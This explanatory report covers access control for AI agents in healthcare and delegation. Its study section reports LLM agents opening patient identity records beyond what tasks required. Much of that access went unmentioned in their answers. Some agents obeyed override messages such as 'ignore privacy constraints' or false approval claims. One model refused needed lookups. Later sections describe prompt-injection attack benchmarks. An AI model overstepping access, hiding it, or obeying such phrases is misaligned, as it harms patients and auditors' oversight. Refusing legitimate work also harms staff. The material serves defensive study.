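These are the results for the clinical tasks at levels 1 to 3, using the original wording:

| Model | Unnecessary access | Silent access |
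|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |

These averages are not forecasts for a hospital, because six of the seven equally weighted messages put pressure on the agent. With a plain request, the three weaker models used the identity tool unnecessarily in only 0.3% to 1.3% of trials. Silent access fell to zero when a plain request was combined with a level 2 or level 3 policy.

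The models also differ in how their developers serve them and how much reasoning they did, so Lee and colleagues don't treat the table as a controlled ranking. Still, a gap between 24% and zero is large enough to matter when choosing a model. The trials ran in May and June 2026, and several of these developers have since released stronger models.

Stricter policies helped. At level 0, the three weaker models made unnecessary calls in between 13.8% and 96.9% of trials, depending on the model. At level 3 the range was 1.3% to 6.7%. But most of the remaining access was hard to see from the answers:

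| Model at level 3 | Unnecessary access | Silent access | Share of unnecessary access that was silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 4.6% | 2.2% | 48% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 1.3% | 1.1% | About 85% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 6.7% | 6.2% | 93% |

Across levels 1 to 3, about half of Qwen's unnecessary access was silent. Under the strictest policy, 93% was silent, so an auditor who read only the answers would have missed those cases. Millstone and colleagues also found that prompt rules reduced what agents disclosed far more than what they read.

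Looking up identifiers didn't noticeably improve the answers either. When GPT-5.4 graded them on a four-point scale, answers written after unnecessary access scored between 0.002 and 0.137 points lower on average than the others, which is within the margin of error. (A second AI grader agreed with the first only moderately, so a small benefit is still possible.)

Claude scored perfectly on the clinical tasks, but at level 2 it failed to make 15.4% of the identity lookups that the other tasks required. A receptionist with a legitimate request to confirm a patient's date of birth would sometimes have got no help. A hospital has to measure missed lookups as well as unnecessary access, since an agent that never opens any records would also score zero for unnecessary access.

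### A user who claims to have approval

The most effective message was an unsupported claim that a revised compliance protocol had approved the use of every tool. At levels 1 to 3, the three weaker models used the identity tool in 43% to 76% of clinical trials with this message, compared with about 1% or less with a plain request.

Even under the strictest policy, the claim often worked. Each cell below shows silent access in 500 trials:

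| Message, at level 3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-OSS-120b | Qwen3.6-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Every tool is approved" | 60 | 0 | 191 |
| "Ignore privacy constraints" | 17 | 38 | 25 |
| "Pull up the full chart first" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Plain request, auditor, data format or emergency | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-OSS resisted the claim of approval but was more likely to comply when the user told it to ignore the rules. A hospital that tested the models with only one of these messages could easily have misjudged which was safest.

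In one trial, Qwen's written reasoning included the policy's restriction on the identity tool but treated the user's instruction as overriding it. In 8% to 30% of unnecessary calls, the model's reasoning identified the data as protected, but the model made the call anyway. These figures are rough because the two AI raters that sorted the reasoning agreed on this category only about half the time, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what caused its decision.

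The model had no way to check the claim. As with payments, the enforcement point should look up the approval itself, so that even an official-sounding chat message can't substitute for it.

All the false claims in the experiment came from the user. The patient records contained no hidden instructions, so the results don't show how the agents would respond to a forged approval in a scanned letter.

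### Three gates in front of the identity tool

Lee and colleagues then tried checking each identity lookup before it ran. They took the 5,188 lookups that DeepSeek had proposed at level 3 across all five wordings. Of these, 1,356 were for clinical tasks and therefore unnecessary, and 3,832 were for tasks that required an identifier. Three different gates judged the same lookups:

| Gate | Unnecessary lookups allowed | Necessary lookups refused |
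|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek judges its own proposals | 12 of 1,356 (0.9%) | 48 of 3,832 (1.3%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 judges them | 0 of 1,356 | 22 of 3,832 (0.6%) |
| A fixed rule based on the type of task | 0 of 1,356 | 0 of 3,832 |

Without a gate, silent access occurred in 3.72% of the clinical trials. DeepSeek's self-check reduced this to about 0.02%, and the other two gates eliminated it.

DeepSeek's improvement is striking because the same model had just proposed the lookups. As the gate, it had a single question to answer and a clear rule for answering it, but as the agent it had been trying to complete a task. All twelve of DeepSeek's mistakes came when the user had said to ignore privacy constraints. Claude made fewer mistakes, which fits the earlier finding that models are poor at catching their own, though Claude may also just be the better judge.

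However, these numbers are close to the best that such gates could achieve, because the researchers gave the gates the same criterion they had used to label the tasks. A task needed identifiers if it involved identity, contact details, insurance, legal identifiers or matching records. The fixed rule used the labels themselves, so it could hardly make an error. The experiment shows that a gate can apply a good definition of necessity, but the hospital still has to write that definition.

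That may be harder than it looks, because the researchers assigned the labels without clinician review. A pharmacist might reasonably want a name and date of birth before a drug-interaction check, to confirm that the prescription belongs to the right patient. That lookup would be unnecessary under the study's labels.

The test was also easier for the gates than a hospital would be. The list of proposals was fixed, so a refused agent could not try again with a better justification. For tasks that required identifiers, the tests covered only plain requests and emergencies. Putting clinical facts and identifiers behind separate tools also doesn't remove names from the text of real clinical notes.

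The study also used "necessary" in a coarse sense. An agent that needed a patient's date of birth received the address, social security number and passport number as well. A hospital should split a tool that returns all of these together, so that a request for a date of birth returns only that.

When the hospital knows the task in advance, it can avoid most of this by leaving the identity tool out of the agent's list of tools. The referral agent could write its letter about "the patient", and the letter software could insert the name and date of birth before the clinician reviews and signs it. A model-based gate makes more sense for a general assistant, whose task has to be inferred from free text. The gate adds a model call to each lookup, and if another company runs the model, that company also handles the request.

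### Privacy law written as logic

Auditors need to examine the access log because an agent's answer may not show which records it accessed. But a log with thousands of entries per morning is too long for a person to read, so researchers have tried to translate privacy law into rules that software can apply.

DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, formalized the parts of two US laws that govern the transmission of personal information. One was HIPAA and the other was the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which covers customer information at financial institutions. The HIPAA part came to 84 clauses. Leaving out the many exceptions, the overall structure is:

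allowed(d) ⇔ (P₁ ∨ … ∨ Pₘ) ∧ (N₁ ∧ … ∧ Nₙ)

Here d is a disclosure, each P is a clause that permits certain disclosures, and each N is a restriction. A disclosure needs at least one clause that permits it and must satisfy every restriction that applies. For example, one clause permits a hospital to share information for treatment, and a restriction requires the patient's authorization for most uses of psychotherapy notes.

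The researchers needed a specially designed logic because the laws refer to purposes, deadlines and their own other clauses. While translating the laws, they also found ambiguities that they had to resolve before they could write a formula.

Translating all of HIPAA into formulas doesn't make every clause checkable by a computer. For example, HIPAA lets a hospital disclose information if it believes in good faith that this is necessary to prevent a serious and imminent threat to someone's safety. A formula can include the condition "believes in good faith", but a computer can't determine from a log whether the hospital held that belief.

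### Auditing a log with missing facts

*Policy Auditing over Incomplete Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) presents an algorithm that checks as much of a policy as the log allows and outputs the rest, called the residual policy. When someone adds more information, the algorithm continues from the residual policy instead of starting again.

Suppose an auditor checks the referral letter for patient 4471 against the treatment clause:

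| Condition | What the log shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient is a health care provider | The specialist is in the provider directory | Met |
| The purpose is treatment | Nothing | Left over |

The only question left in the residual is whether the letter was sent for treatment. If the auditor finds the referral order and answers yes, the clause permits the letter. If the recipient had been an employer, the algorithm would have rejected this clause and moved on to the others without anyone having to determine the purpose.

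The logic can express all 84 HIPAA clauses, and on simulated logs the algorithm was fast enough for practical use. People still had to supply the facts that depend on judgment, such as purposes and beliefs. The algorithm also has to wait until a deadline passes to check conditions that depend on it.

AI agents could make these gaps smaller. When a nurse opens a record, the purpose goes unrecorded unless the system requires a reason. When the referral agent opens one, the host can identify the order that started the session and attach the order number to every log entry. Lee and colleagues similarly recommend that logs record the task and the purpose of each tool call. The host should supply this information, because an agent that opened the wrong record could also give a plausible but wrong reason for it.

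If the log includes the order number, a simple program can check that each record the agent opened belongs to the patient on the order. If the hospital has listed which tasks need an identity lookup, the program can also flag lookups made during other tasks. A clinician has to judge whether the agent needed ten years of test results or only two, perhaps by reviewing a random sample of sessions each week.

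### When staff override the rules

Roles can't cover every situation. For example, an unconscious patient may arrive at a hospital where nobody on duty has permission to open the record. HIPAA's Security Rule requires hospitals to have a procedure for getting necessary information in an emergency. Hospital systems commonly provide an emergency override, often called "break-glass" after fire alarms behind glass panels. A doctor states a reason and gets access immediately, and the hospital reviews the access later.

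The override works only if people use it rarely. Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs*, examined logs from hospitals in central Norway whose staff could open records outside their normal permissions by giving a reason. In one month, 43% of users did so, opening the records of 54% of patients. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that such accesses could no longer be considered exceptions. The log was too large to audit for misuse, and the reasons staff gave weren't very informative.

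If nearly half of the users need an exception in a month, the ordinary permissions probably don't fit the work, so the Norwegian staff weren't necessarily snooping. The hospital should look for common patterns, such as specialists who consult for another ward, and turn them into normal permissions. That would leave few enough overrides for someone to read.

### An override limited by vital signs

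A traditional override usually opens the whole record. Muslim and Grégoire (2026), in *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework*, propose a narrower version that opens only the parts related to the emergency. Suppose a doctor is treating an unconscious patient with dangerously low blood oxygen:

1. The doctor logs in, and the system identifies the patient from a biometric reading, such as a fingerprint.
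2. Medical devices send the patient's heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen level.
3. Fixed rules map these measurements to one or more emergencies, in this case hypoxia.
4. A table of medical relevance lists which categories of past treatment matter for hypoxia.
5. A separate authority checks the request and issues a signed token that names the doctor, the patient and the permitted categories, and expires after a set time.
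6. The system uses the token to retrieve the matching parts of the record, and logs its use.

In the paper's notation, the relevance table is a graph G = (S, L, E). S is the set of emergencies, L is the set of category labels, and E contains the pairs that medical policy links. If the measurements indicate the emergencies S_em, the permitted labels are

L_em = {l ∈ L : (s, l) ∈ E for some s ∈ S_em}

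This calculation doesn't use the patient's consent settings, so an earlier block on cardiology records can't hide them from a doctor during a cardiac arrest, even if the patient intended it to.

In simulations with 500-item records, the doctor received between 35 items (for low blood sugar) and 110 (for trauma), or 7% to 22% of the record. With 1,000 items, the share fell to between 4.5% and 14.6%. Muslim and Grégoire conclude that the method keeps clinically essential information, but the simulations measured only how much it removed. Like the gates that were given the labelling rule, the method used the same labels to choose the data and to define what was relevant. If a dermatologist recorded a penicillin allergy during a visit labelled "skin condition", the trauma team might not see it. Including allergies and current medicines in every emergency summary would be safer.

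The vital signs could also fail to show an emergency. A patient who has just taken an overdose may still have a normal heart rate and oxygen level, and the doctor would then need another way to access the patient's records.

Most of the framework concerns ordinary consent. A patient can permit or deny a named clinician access to one record or to a whole episode of care, such as a hospital stay. Patients can always access their own records, and clinicians can always access the records they wrote. Before a new instruction takes effect, software checks it against the existing ones and rejects contradictions. Removing contradictions and duplicates early leaves fewer instructions to evaluate for each request, and in the tests the system made decisions faster than a standard XACML system.

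The printed rules contain a serious gap, though. Two instructions count as contradictory only if they apply to exactly the same target. Suppose a patient lets Dr. Berg see everything from a hospital stay, then denies Dr. Berg access to one HIV test from that stay. The targets differ, so the system accepts both instructions. The system grants access if any valid permission covers the request, so Dr. Berg can see the test under the permission for the whole stay, despite the patient's refusal. Either a deny-overrides rule or a conflict check that compared overlapping targets would fix this.

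### Should an agent ever trigger an override?

An emergency override grants access before anyone reviews the reason for it. The later review deters misuse because a doctor who opens a neighbor's file out of curiosity expects to explain it to the privacy office and could lose a job or a medical license. An AI agent has no job or license to lose, and it can write a plausible reason for every record it opens. The Norwegian study suggests that reviewers learn little from stated reasons even when people write them.

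Muslim and Grégoire's framework doesn't let agents request emergency access, since its formal definition requires the requester to be a health care professional. The experiment on silent access gives another reason for caution, because two of the three weaker models often accepted a false claim of approval despite a strict policy. Under that policy, a false emergency didn't lead any of the three to access identifiers silently. This is reassuring, but none of them had an emergency override, so the experiment didn't test whether they would misuse one.

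When an agent monitoring patients overnight notices that someone's oxygen level is falling, it can immediately alert a doctor and prepare an emergency override request for the doctor to confirm. The doctor has to come to the bedside anyway, and confirming the request takes one tap on a phone and a few seconds. This weakens the best argument for letting the agent use the override itself, which is that waiting two minutes for a doctor to approve access to the record could harm the patient.

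For cases when no doctor can be reached in time, the hospital can write an ordinary permission in advance. For example, the agent may send the patient's allergies, medicines and main diagnoses to the emergency team if a bedside monitor reports an oxygen level below a certain limit. The hospital can test this rule beforehand and check every use of it automatically. The monitor must send the measurement straight to the enforcement point, so that a prompt injection can't fake an emergency.

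A true override is for situations nobody foresaw, so no rule can describe when to use it. Someone has to judge whether the situation justifies breaking the normal rule, and that person should be accountable for the decision. An agent therefore shouldn't trigger an override itself, even if it's usually right about emergencies.

The referral agent does need a way to ask for an exception. Lee and colleagues recommend that every refusal come with a logged way to get an exception that someone vouches for, because a flat refusal could encourage workarounds. For the referral agent, this could be a button that sends the clinician the refused request and the reason for it. If the clinician approves, the log should name both the clinician and the agent that used the access. The permission should cover one patient and expire when the task ends, and the host then has to clear the data from the agent's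 context.

### Permission schemes for health care agents

In 2026, US health organizations began publishing their own guidance on what agents may do. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, reports that industry groups were acting while there was no federal regulation. The American Medical Association (AMA) framework, released in October, covers which clinical tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for its actions. It also requires evidence that the agent performs well and continues to do so. This resembles Shajari's proposal for permissions that depend on current evidence.

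According to Imprivata, the Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body that works on cybersecurity, advises that AI should recommend changes to medicines or orders and leave it to people to carry them out. An enforcement point can apply this rule easily by letting an agent create a draft prescription and refusing any call that would make the prescription active.

Neither approach deals directly with unnecessary reading. An agent could recommend the right dose, leave the decision to a doctor and still have looked up the patient's passport number along the way. Roberts and Kowalczyk (2026) come closer in *Agentic AI in Healthcare*, written for an association of health record vendors and a physicians' committee. They argue that hospitals must govern the steps an agent takes as well as the answer it gives, which in practice means checking and logging each tool call.

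Businesses outside health care are watching these efforts. PYMNTS's *Why CFOs Should Look to Healthcare for Agentic B2B’s Permission Layer* (2026) describes health care as an early laboratory for deciding how much authority to give an agent once a system has confirmed its identity. The article distinguishes between permission to observe, recommend, negotiate, make commitments and pay.

On that scale, the referral agent may observe and recommend, and a clinician's signature commits the hospital to sending the letter. The payments agent may take every step, including payment, within its limit. The scale works well for money, because an agent can't lose money by only observing an invoice. It suits patient records less well, because observing a diagnosis is already a privacy risk. A hospital should therefore divide "observe" into smaller permissions, such as reading laboratory results without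 a name, confirming a date of birth, or opening the full chart.

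## Permissions passed from agent to agent

A permission to confirm one patient's date of birth protects the rest of the chart only if it stays that narrow. When the referral agent hands part of its work to another agent, the second agent may have broader permissions. Programmers ran into this problem decades before AI agents existed.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a program, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language. Tymshare let the compiler write to any file in the compiler's directory so that it could save these statistics, but the directory also held the company's billing records. One customer named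 the billing file for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because it had permission to write there.

The customer couldn't have changed that file directly, but the compiler could because it held authority from both the customer and Tymshare and had no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some of its programs soon needed more than two.

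Hardy's preferred solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing the file's name. A customer who had no capability for the billing file couldn't give one to the compiler.

An AI agent can easily become a confused deputy. Suppose the referral agent asks a scheduling agent to book a visit for patient 4471. The scheduling agent serves the whole hospital and can open anyone's appointments. If a prompt injection makes the referral agent send a different patient's number, the scheduling agent will use its own broad permission to open that patient's appointments. With capabilities, the referral agent would pass a reference that opens only patient 4471's appointments, and it would have no reference to anyone else's.

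### What a token records

In practice, many agent systems pass authority on through access tokens. Jones and colleagues (2020), in the internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define how a service can trade one token for another in order to call a second service on a user's behalf. The new token can allow impersonation, which makes the caller indistinguishable from the user. Or it can express delegation, which keeps the two apart. If Dr. Adams orders a referral, the scheduling agent's token might contain these names:

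- Subject: Dr. Adams
- Current actor: the scheduling agent
- Prior actor: the referral agent

Naming the actor in the token helps with accountability because, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), it lets logs distinguish an agent's actions from its user's, which they often fail to do.

But recording a chain of delegates does not narrow their authority. If Dr. Adams can read and edit charts, the scheduling agent's token may permit both, even when every name in the chain is correct. The server that issues the token can choose a narrower scope, which the standard suggests as a protection against abuse but does not require. A service that receives the token must ignore the prior actors when it decides whether to grant access, because the standard treats them as "informational only".

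Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose six ways to preserve and check the chain across several exchanges. That would make the history more reliable, but a verified list of names doesn't limit what the last agent can do. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) requires that a delegate never hold more permissions than its delegator. This narrowing is called attenuation. Zhou and Zhang describe a system that achieves it with Macaroons, tokens to which any holder can add restrictions that later holders can't remove. *AI Identity* (2026) concludes that OAuth handles a single hand-off well, but the rules for narrowing authority over several hand-offs were not yet in production in April 2026.

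### Scopes that can only shrink

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, has ordinary software calculate each agent's authority. A gateway between the agents and their tools intercepts every call and holds a signed record of what each agent may do. The record includes a scope with four parts:

S = (R, A, D, X)

R is the set of permitted resources, A the permitted types of action, D the permitted classes of data, and X the combinations of actions that the session forbids. X is needed because two permissions that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together. For example, an agent allowed to read charts and to email people outside the hospital can leak a chart without exceeding either permission.

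When one agent delegates to another, the gateway intersects the delegator's scope with the scope of the delegate's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The delegate receives only the resources, actions and data classes that appear in both scopes, along with every prohibition that appears in either.

Suppose Dr. Adams starts a referral session. In the first step, the referral agent receives its scope (sending a signed letter is a separate action, omitted here):

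| | Dr. Adams holds | Referral agent's role | Referral agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Chart 4471, letters, calendar, outgoing mail, pharmacy orders | Chart 4471, letters, calendar, outgoing mail | Chart 4471, letters, calendar, outgoing mail |
| Actions | Read chart, edit chart, draft letter, book visit, email outside | Read chart, draft letter, book visit, email outside | Read chart, draft letter, book visit, email outside |
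| Data | Clinical, contact, appointments | Clinical, contact, appointments | Clinical, contact, appointments |
| Forbidden together | None | Read chart + email outside | Read chart + email outside |

In the second step, the referral agent delegates the booking:

| | Referral agent holds | Scheduling agent's role | Scheduling agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Chart 4471, letters, calendar, outgoing mail | Calendar, room list, outgoing mail | Calendar, outgoing mail |
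| Actions | Read chart, draft letter, book visit, email outside | Book visit, cancel visit, email outside | Book visit, email outside |
| Data | Clinical, contact, appointments | Contact, appointments | Contact, appointments |
| Forbidden together | Read chart + email outside | Book visit + cancel visit | Both pairs |

The scheduling agent can normally cancel visits, but it can't for this referral because the referral agent didn't have that permission to pass on. This also solves the confused deputy problem, as long as the gateway applies the narrowed scope to everything the scheduling agent does for the referral.

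The scheduling agent still has permission to send outside email, but it can't use that permission once the referral agent has read the chart. The gateway keeps one history for the whole session, so the two actions count as a combination even though different agents perform them. Blocking the email is useful if the referral agent copied a diagnosis into its booking request, but the same rule blocks a harmless email asking the specialist's office for a free slot. The hospital could lift the ban on the pair by declaring at the start that the task needs both actions, but that would make leaks possible again.

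### A budget for the whole chain

Each session also has budgets that limit six things: how many times agents may delegate, the total damage they could do, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, actions that cross between domains, and computing costs. The limits can only fall from one agent to the next, and whatever the delegators have already used counts against the delegate's budgets.

For the damage budget, Muruaga gives every resource a score between 0 and 1:

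score = 0.4 × reach + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

In the paper's illustrations, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared document 0.40, a customer's personal record 0.72 and an outside email 0.78. Suppose the hospital gives a chart the same score as the customer record and starts the session with a limit of 2.0. By default, the limit falls to 70% of its previous value at each hand-off:

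| | Limit | Spent | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Adams starts the session | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| The referral agent starts | 1.40 | 0 | 1.40 |
| The referral agent reads the chart | 1.40 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| The scheduling agent starts | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| The scheduling agent books a visit | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.12 |

If looking up free slots doesn't count toward the limit, the scheduling agent can book one visit but not a second, because 0.14 is more than 0.12. It couldn't send an outside email even without the forbidden pair. The limit of 2.0 is probably too tight, because the scheduling agent can't rebook if the patient is busy that day and the referral agent can't reopen the chart to check a detail.

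### Two theorems and what they assume

Muruaga's first theorem, Blast Radius Monotonicity, is that a delegate can never reach more than its delegator:

BR(pᵢ) ⊆ BR(pᵢ₋₁)

BR(p) is the set of resources in agent p's scope whose scores fit within its remaining budget. After reading the chart, the referral agent can still reach the letters and the calendar, while the scheduling agent can reach only the calendar. The proof assumes that scopes narrow by the rule above, that delegates inherit spent budgets, and that a resource has the same score for every agent. Under those conditions, a hand-off can't add resources to the set. It doesn't have to remove any, so a hospital with carelessly broad roles would satisfy the theorem and gain little.

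The other theorem, Composition Soundness, concerns forbidden outcomes such as a leaked chart. If each such outcome requires at least one particular pair of actions, and X contains one of those pairs for every outcome, then no sequence of permitted calls can produce a forbidden outcome, because the gateway would refuse whichever action in the pair came second. X must also stay fixed during the session. The gateway must check calls one at a time, because otherwise two agents could each perform one action of a forbidden pair at the same moment.

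The proof is short because most of the difficulty is in writing a complete list. Some leaks contain no forbidden pair. For example, an agent might read a chart, save the text to a file and then send it to a colleague inside the hospital. Muruaga therefore also allows the list to include ordered combinations of three or more actions. Nobody has yet checked either proof by computer.

### Attacks blocked and tasks lost

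The evaluation covers 3,154 cases, many of them from InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two public collections of attacks on agents. For InjecAgent, Muruaga gave the gateway prepared sequences of calls without running a model. For AgentDojo, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, to simulate a model that the attacker fully controls. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

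| Test | Type of attack | Without the gateway | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Data theft (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | Direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo | Data theft | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo | Manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Data theft usually takes two steps, reading and sending, so forbidding combinations of actions works well against it. Such rules can't stop an attack that needs only one permitted action, such as a payment to the wrong account. Muruaga leaves other software to check arguments, so a payments agent would still need the supplier list.

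Destruction and manipulation fell mainly because the gateway also compares each action with the task declared at the start of the session. This comparison is coarse, and 14 of the 18 AgentDojo attacks that still succeeded used the same type of action as the user's own task. For example, if the user asks for a calendar entry, an attacker's calendar entry looks legitimate too. The other four succeeded because the list didn't forbid combining reading and deleting in the same session. When Muruaga removed one pair from the InjecAgent list, the success rate of data thefts rose from zero to 39.9%.

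The gateway also prevented the agents from completing some legitimate tasks. In 949 AgentDojo cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of completed tasks fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve those actions. The drop was larger than average for banking tasks, where completion fell from 68.8% to 50.0% without approvals and to 58.8% with them.

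These figures are weak evidence about delegation because the attacks target a single agent's tool calls. The direct evidence comes from 99 scenarios that Muruaga wrote, with chains of two to eight hops, and the gateway made the expected decision in all of them. On AgentDojo, Progent, a rival system that does not narrow authority at each hand-off, also blocked every attack and completed slightly more tasks in the two domains that Muruaga compared. The main reason to choose Bounded Agents is therefore its guarantee about delegation chains. That guarantee applies only within a session, so an agent can still read a chart in one session and email it in another.

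### Two delegates and one purchase

Narrowing each delegate's authority doesn't control what several delegates do together. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent that may buy one item delegates to two purchasing agents and permits each to buy one. Each stays within its own limit, but together they buy two items, one more than the first agent was allowed.

The same could happen with the damage budget. If the referral agent starts two scheduling agents side by side, each begins with a limit of 0.98 and 0.72 already spent, and each can book one visit. The total spent is then 0.72 + 0.14 + 0.14 = 1.00, above the limit. Muruaga's theorem doesn't rule this out because it compares agents along a single chain. To prevent this, the two scheduling agents would have to draw on one shared account.

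Zhou and Zhang's solution is an atomic reservation. Before buying anything, an agent requests part of the limit from a shared record. The record checks what is left and sets aside the requested part in one indivisible step, so two agents can't both claim the last item. The protocol in *Provable Authority* (2026) applies this to money. It reserves the amount against both a per-transaction limit and a total limit, then issues a single-use credential.

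Retries are harder to control. Suppose an agent orders ten scanners and the shop's reply never arrives. Conventional software would send the same request again with the same identifier, so the shop could recognize the duplicate. An AI agent might instead order from another shop, or split the order into two orders of five. In either case, the shop that receives the new order can't recognize it as a retry.

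The agent therefore shouldn't choose the identifier. The host can attach the reservation to the user's original request, so every attempt to fulfill that request has to use the same reservation. As with payments in AID-Guard, an order whose outcome is unknown counts against the limit until the shop confirms otherwise.

### Authority in a credential or in a graph

Bounded Agents relies on one gateway that every call passes through. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, instead put the evidence of authority in credentials that other organizations can check. They propose one token that identifies the user, another that identifies the agent, and a delegation token, signed by the user, that connects the two. The delegation token can include the agent's limits, an expiry time and an address for checking whether the user has revoked it.

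In one of the proposal's examples, a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent process a patient's claim. If they can't verify each other, a third agent could pose as the hospital and submit false claims. The signed tokens would expose the impostor. But the proposal mostly covers delegation from a person to an agent, and it doesn't develop rules for when that agent delegates again.

South and colleagues also want to base limits on resources rather than tasks, because software can reliably enforce "may not open the finance folder" but not "may only prepare the report". A user could describe the limits in ordinary language, have a language model translate them into formal rules, and check the result.

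Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, store delegation as a graph. A line runs from Dr. Adams to the referral agent and another from there to the scheduling agent, and each line can carry conditions such as an expiry time. For every request, the system searches this graph. They prove that an agent gets access only if three things hold:

- some person has permission to use the resource;
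- an unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from that person to the agent;
- the agent has an active session in the right area, such as the cardiology department.

The design adds these rules to a company's existing permissions without changing what its employees can do. On the largest synthetic dataset, with about 786,000 relationships, half of the checks took less than 7 milliseconds. The proof doesn't establish that each delegate's permissions are narrower than its delegator's. Ibrahim and Li leave whoever writes the policy to define what counts as narrower.

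The printed rules can also recreate Hardy's problem. Suppose Dr. Adams and Dr. Brandt, both cardiologists, delegate to the same scheduling agent. While working for Dr. Adams, the agent asks to open the file of a patient whom only Dr. Brandt may see. The system grants access because Dr. Brandt has delegated to the agent and the agent has a session in cardiology. It does not check which doctor the agent is working for. The hospital could prevent this by including the doctor's name in each check, or by giving each doctor a separate agent with its own identity.

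A graph suits a hospital that runs all its own agents, because a change to it takes effect at the next check. But Ibrahim and Li assume a central system that every agent can reach, and an insurer is unlikely to put its agents under the control of the hospital's system. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, makes the broader point that an organization loses direct control once its agents work with those of other organizations. Signed credentials are more practical between organizations, provided that they expire quickly.

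### Who inherits a duty

Suppose the referral agent passes a second agent a summary that the hospital must delete after 30 days. In the draft *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, Bucci and Lu argue that the terms of a delegation should accompany it, but note that systems often pass on only part of them.

The designs above mostly pass on permissions rather than duties. A scope in Bounded Agents cannot specify duties. Ibrahim and Li borrow their idea of delegation from contract law, where it means transferring a duty to someone else, but the "contract" in their model consists of conditions on access. An agent can therefore meet every condition without being told to delete the summary.

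One could extend Muruaga's rule so that duties accumulate down the chain, as forbidden combinations do. This would work for deletion, because every agent that receives the summary creates another copy. It would work badly for notices, because the physician would get a separate message from each agent about the same release. Each agent that receives data should therefore take on the duties about that data, but only one party should hold a duty about an event, preferably the enforcement point where possible.

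The referral agent's operator should also remain responsible after a hand-off. The referral agent still has its own copy to delete, and if operators could shed a duty by delegating it, they could easily avoid blame.

### When the delegator loses permission

Suppose that at 1:50 p.m. the referral agent exchanges its token for a new one that lets the scheduling agent work for an hour. At 2:00, Dr. Adams leaves the hospital, and the hospital immediately revokes the doctor's access. The token exchange standard doesn't tightly link the new token to the old one, so the scheduling agent can keep working until 2:50 unless the hospital's software passes the revocation on. Short token lifetimes reduce this problem. In one of the standard's examples, the token lasts one minute.

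In Ibrahim and Li's graph, the scheduling agent loses access at the next check because no chain leads back to a person with permission. If another doctor has also delegated to the agent, the agent should keep that doctor's work and lose only Dr. Adams's. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that revokes individual links, so an agent keeps access as long as another valid path remains.

Neither method by itself stops work already waiting in a queue. An action may also be under way when the revocation arrives, and Bucci and Lu consider this race unavoidable.

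Ongoing authorization needs a similar link, so that a patient's withdrawal of consent reaches every agent that received part of the chart. The hospital therefore has to record when agents pass on data as well as when they pass on permissions, because a second agent may have received a diagnosis in a message without ever having permission to open the chart.

### Whether two delegates are two parties

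Separation of duties is the easiest of these controls to defeat by delegation, because an agent that prepares a payment may be able to start another agent to approve it, whereas a human employee would need another person to cooperate.

A token's chain of actors would show that the preparer started the approver. But a banking service that follows the token exchange standard can't refuse the approval on that basis, because it must ignore prior actors. The company should apply the rule earlier, when the approver asks for its token. The server that issues tokens can refuse one to any agent that the preparer started.

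Ibrahim and Li's graph allows a more general test, because every valid chain begins with a person. A company could require the preparer's chain and the approver's chain to begin with different people. If both chains began with Alice, the two agents would count as one party, however many other agents were in the chains. The company would also have to check that the preparer and the approver are different agents. Otherwise, Alice and Bob could both delegate to one agent, which would prepare the payment for Alice and approve it for Bob.

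The framework also includes group delegation, which takes effect only after several people approve it, such as two out of three managers. The graph can't count approvals in general, so a separate trusted program has to count them before it records the delegation. That program should count only approvals from people, not their agents, or one manager with two agents could supply both approvals.

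## US banks and outside AI agents

A bank customer who gives an AI agent their password lets it do everything they can do online. In October 2026, several of the largest US banks and brokers said they would not accept this.

A month earlier, Meta had launched a personal AI agent called Muse. Muse can send emails and book travel, and its users can connect their financial accounts through Plaid, a company that links apps to banks (Hong, *'You don't want rogue agents'*, 2026). Amazon soon blocked Muse from its marketplace. Amazon said the agent appeared to capture and store customers' credentials (PYMNTS, *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents*, 2026).

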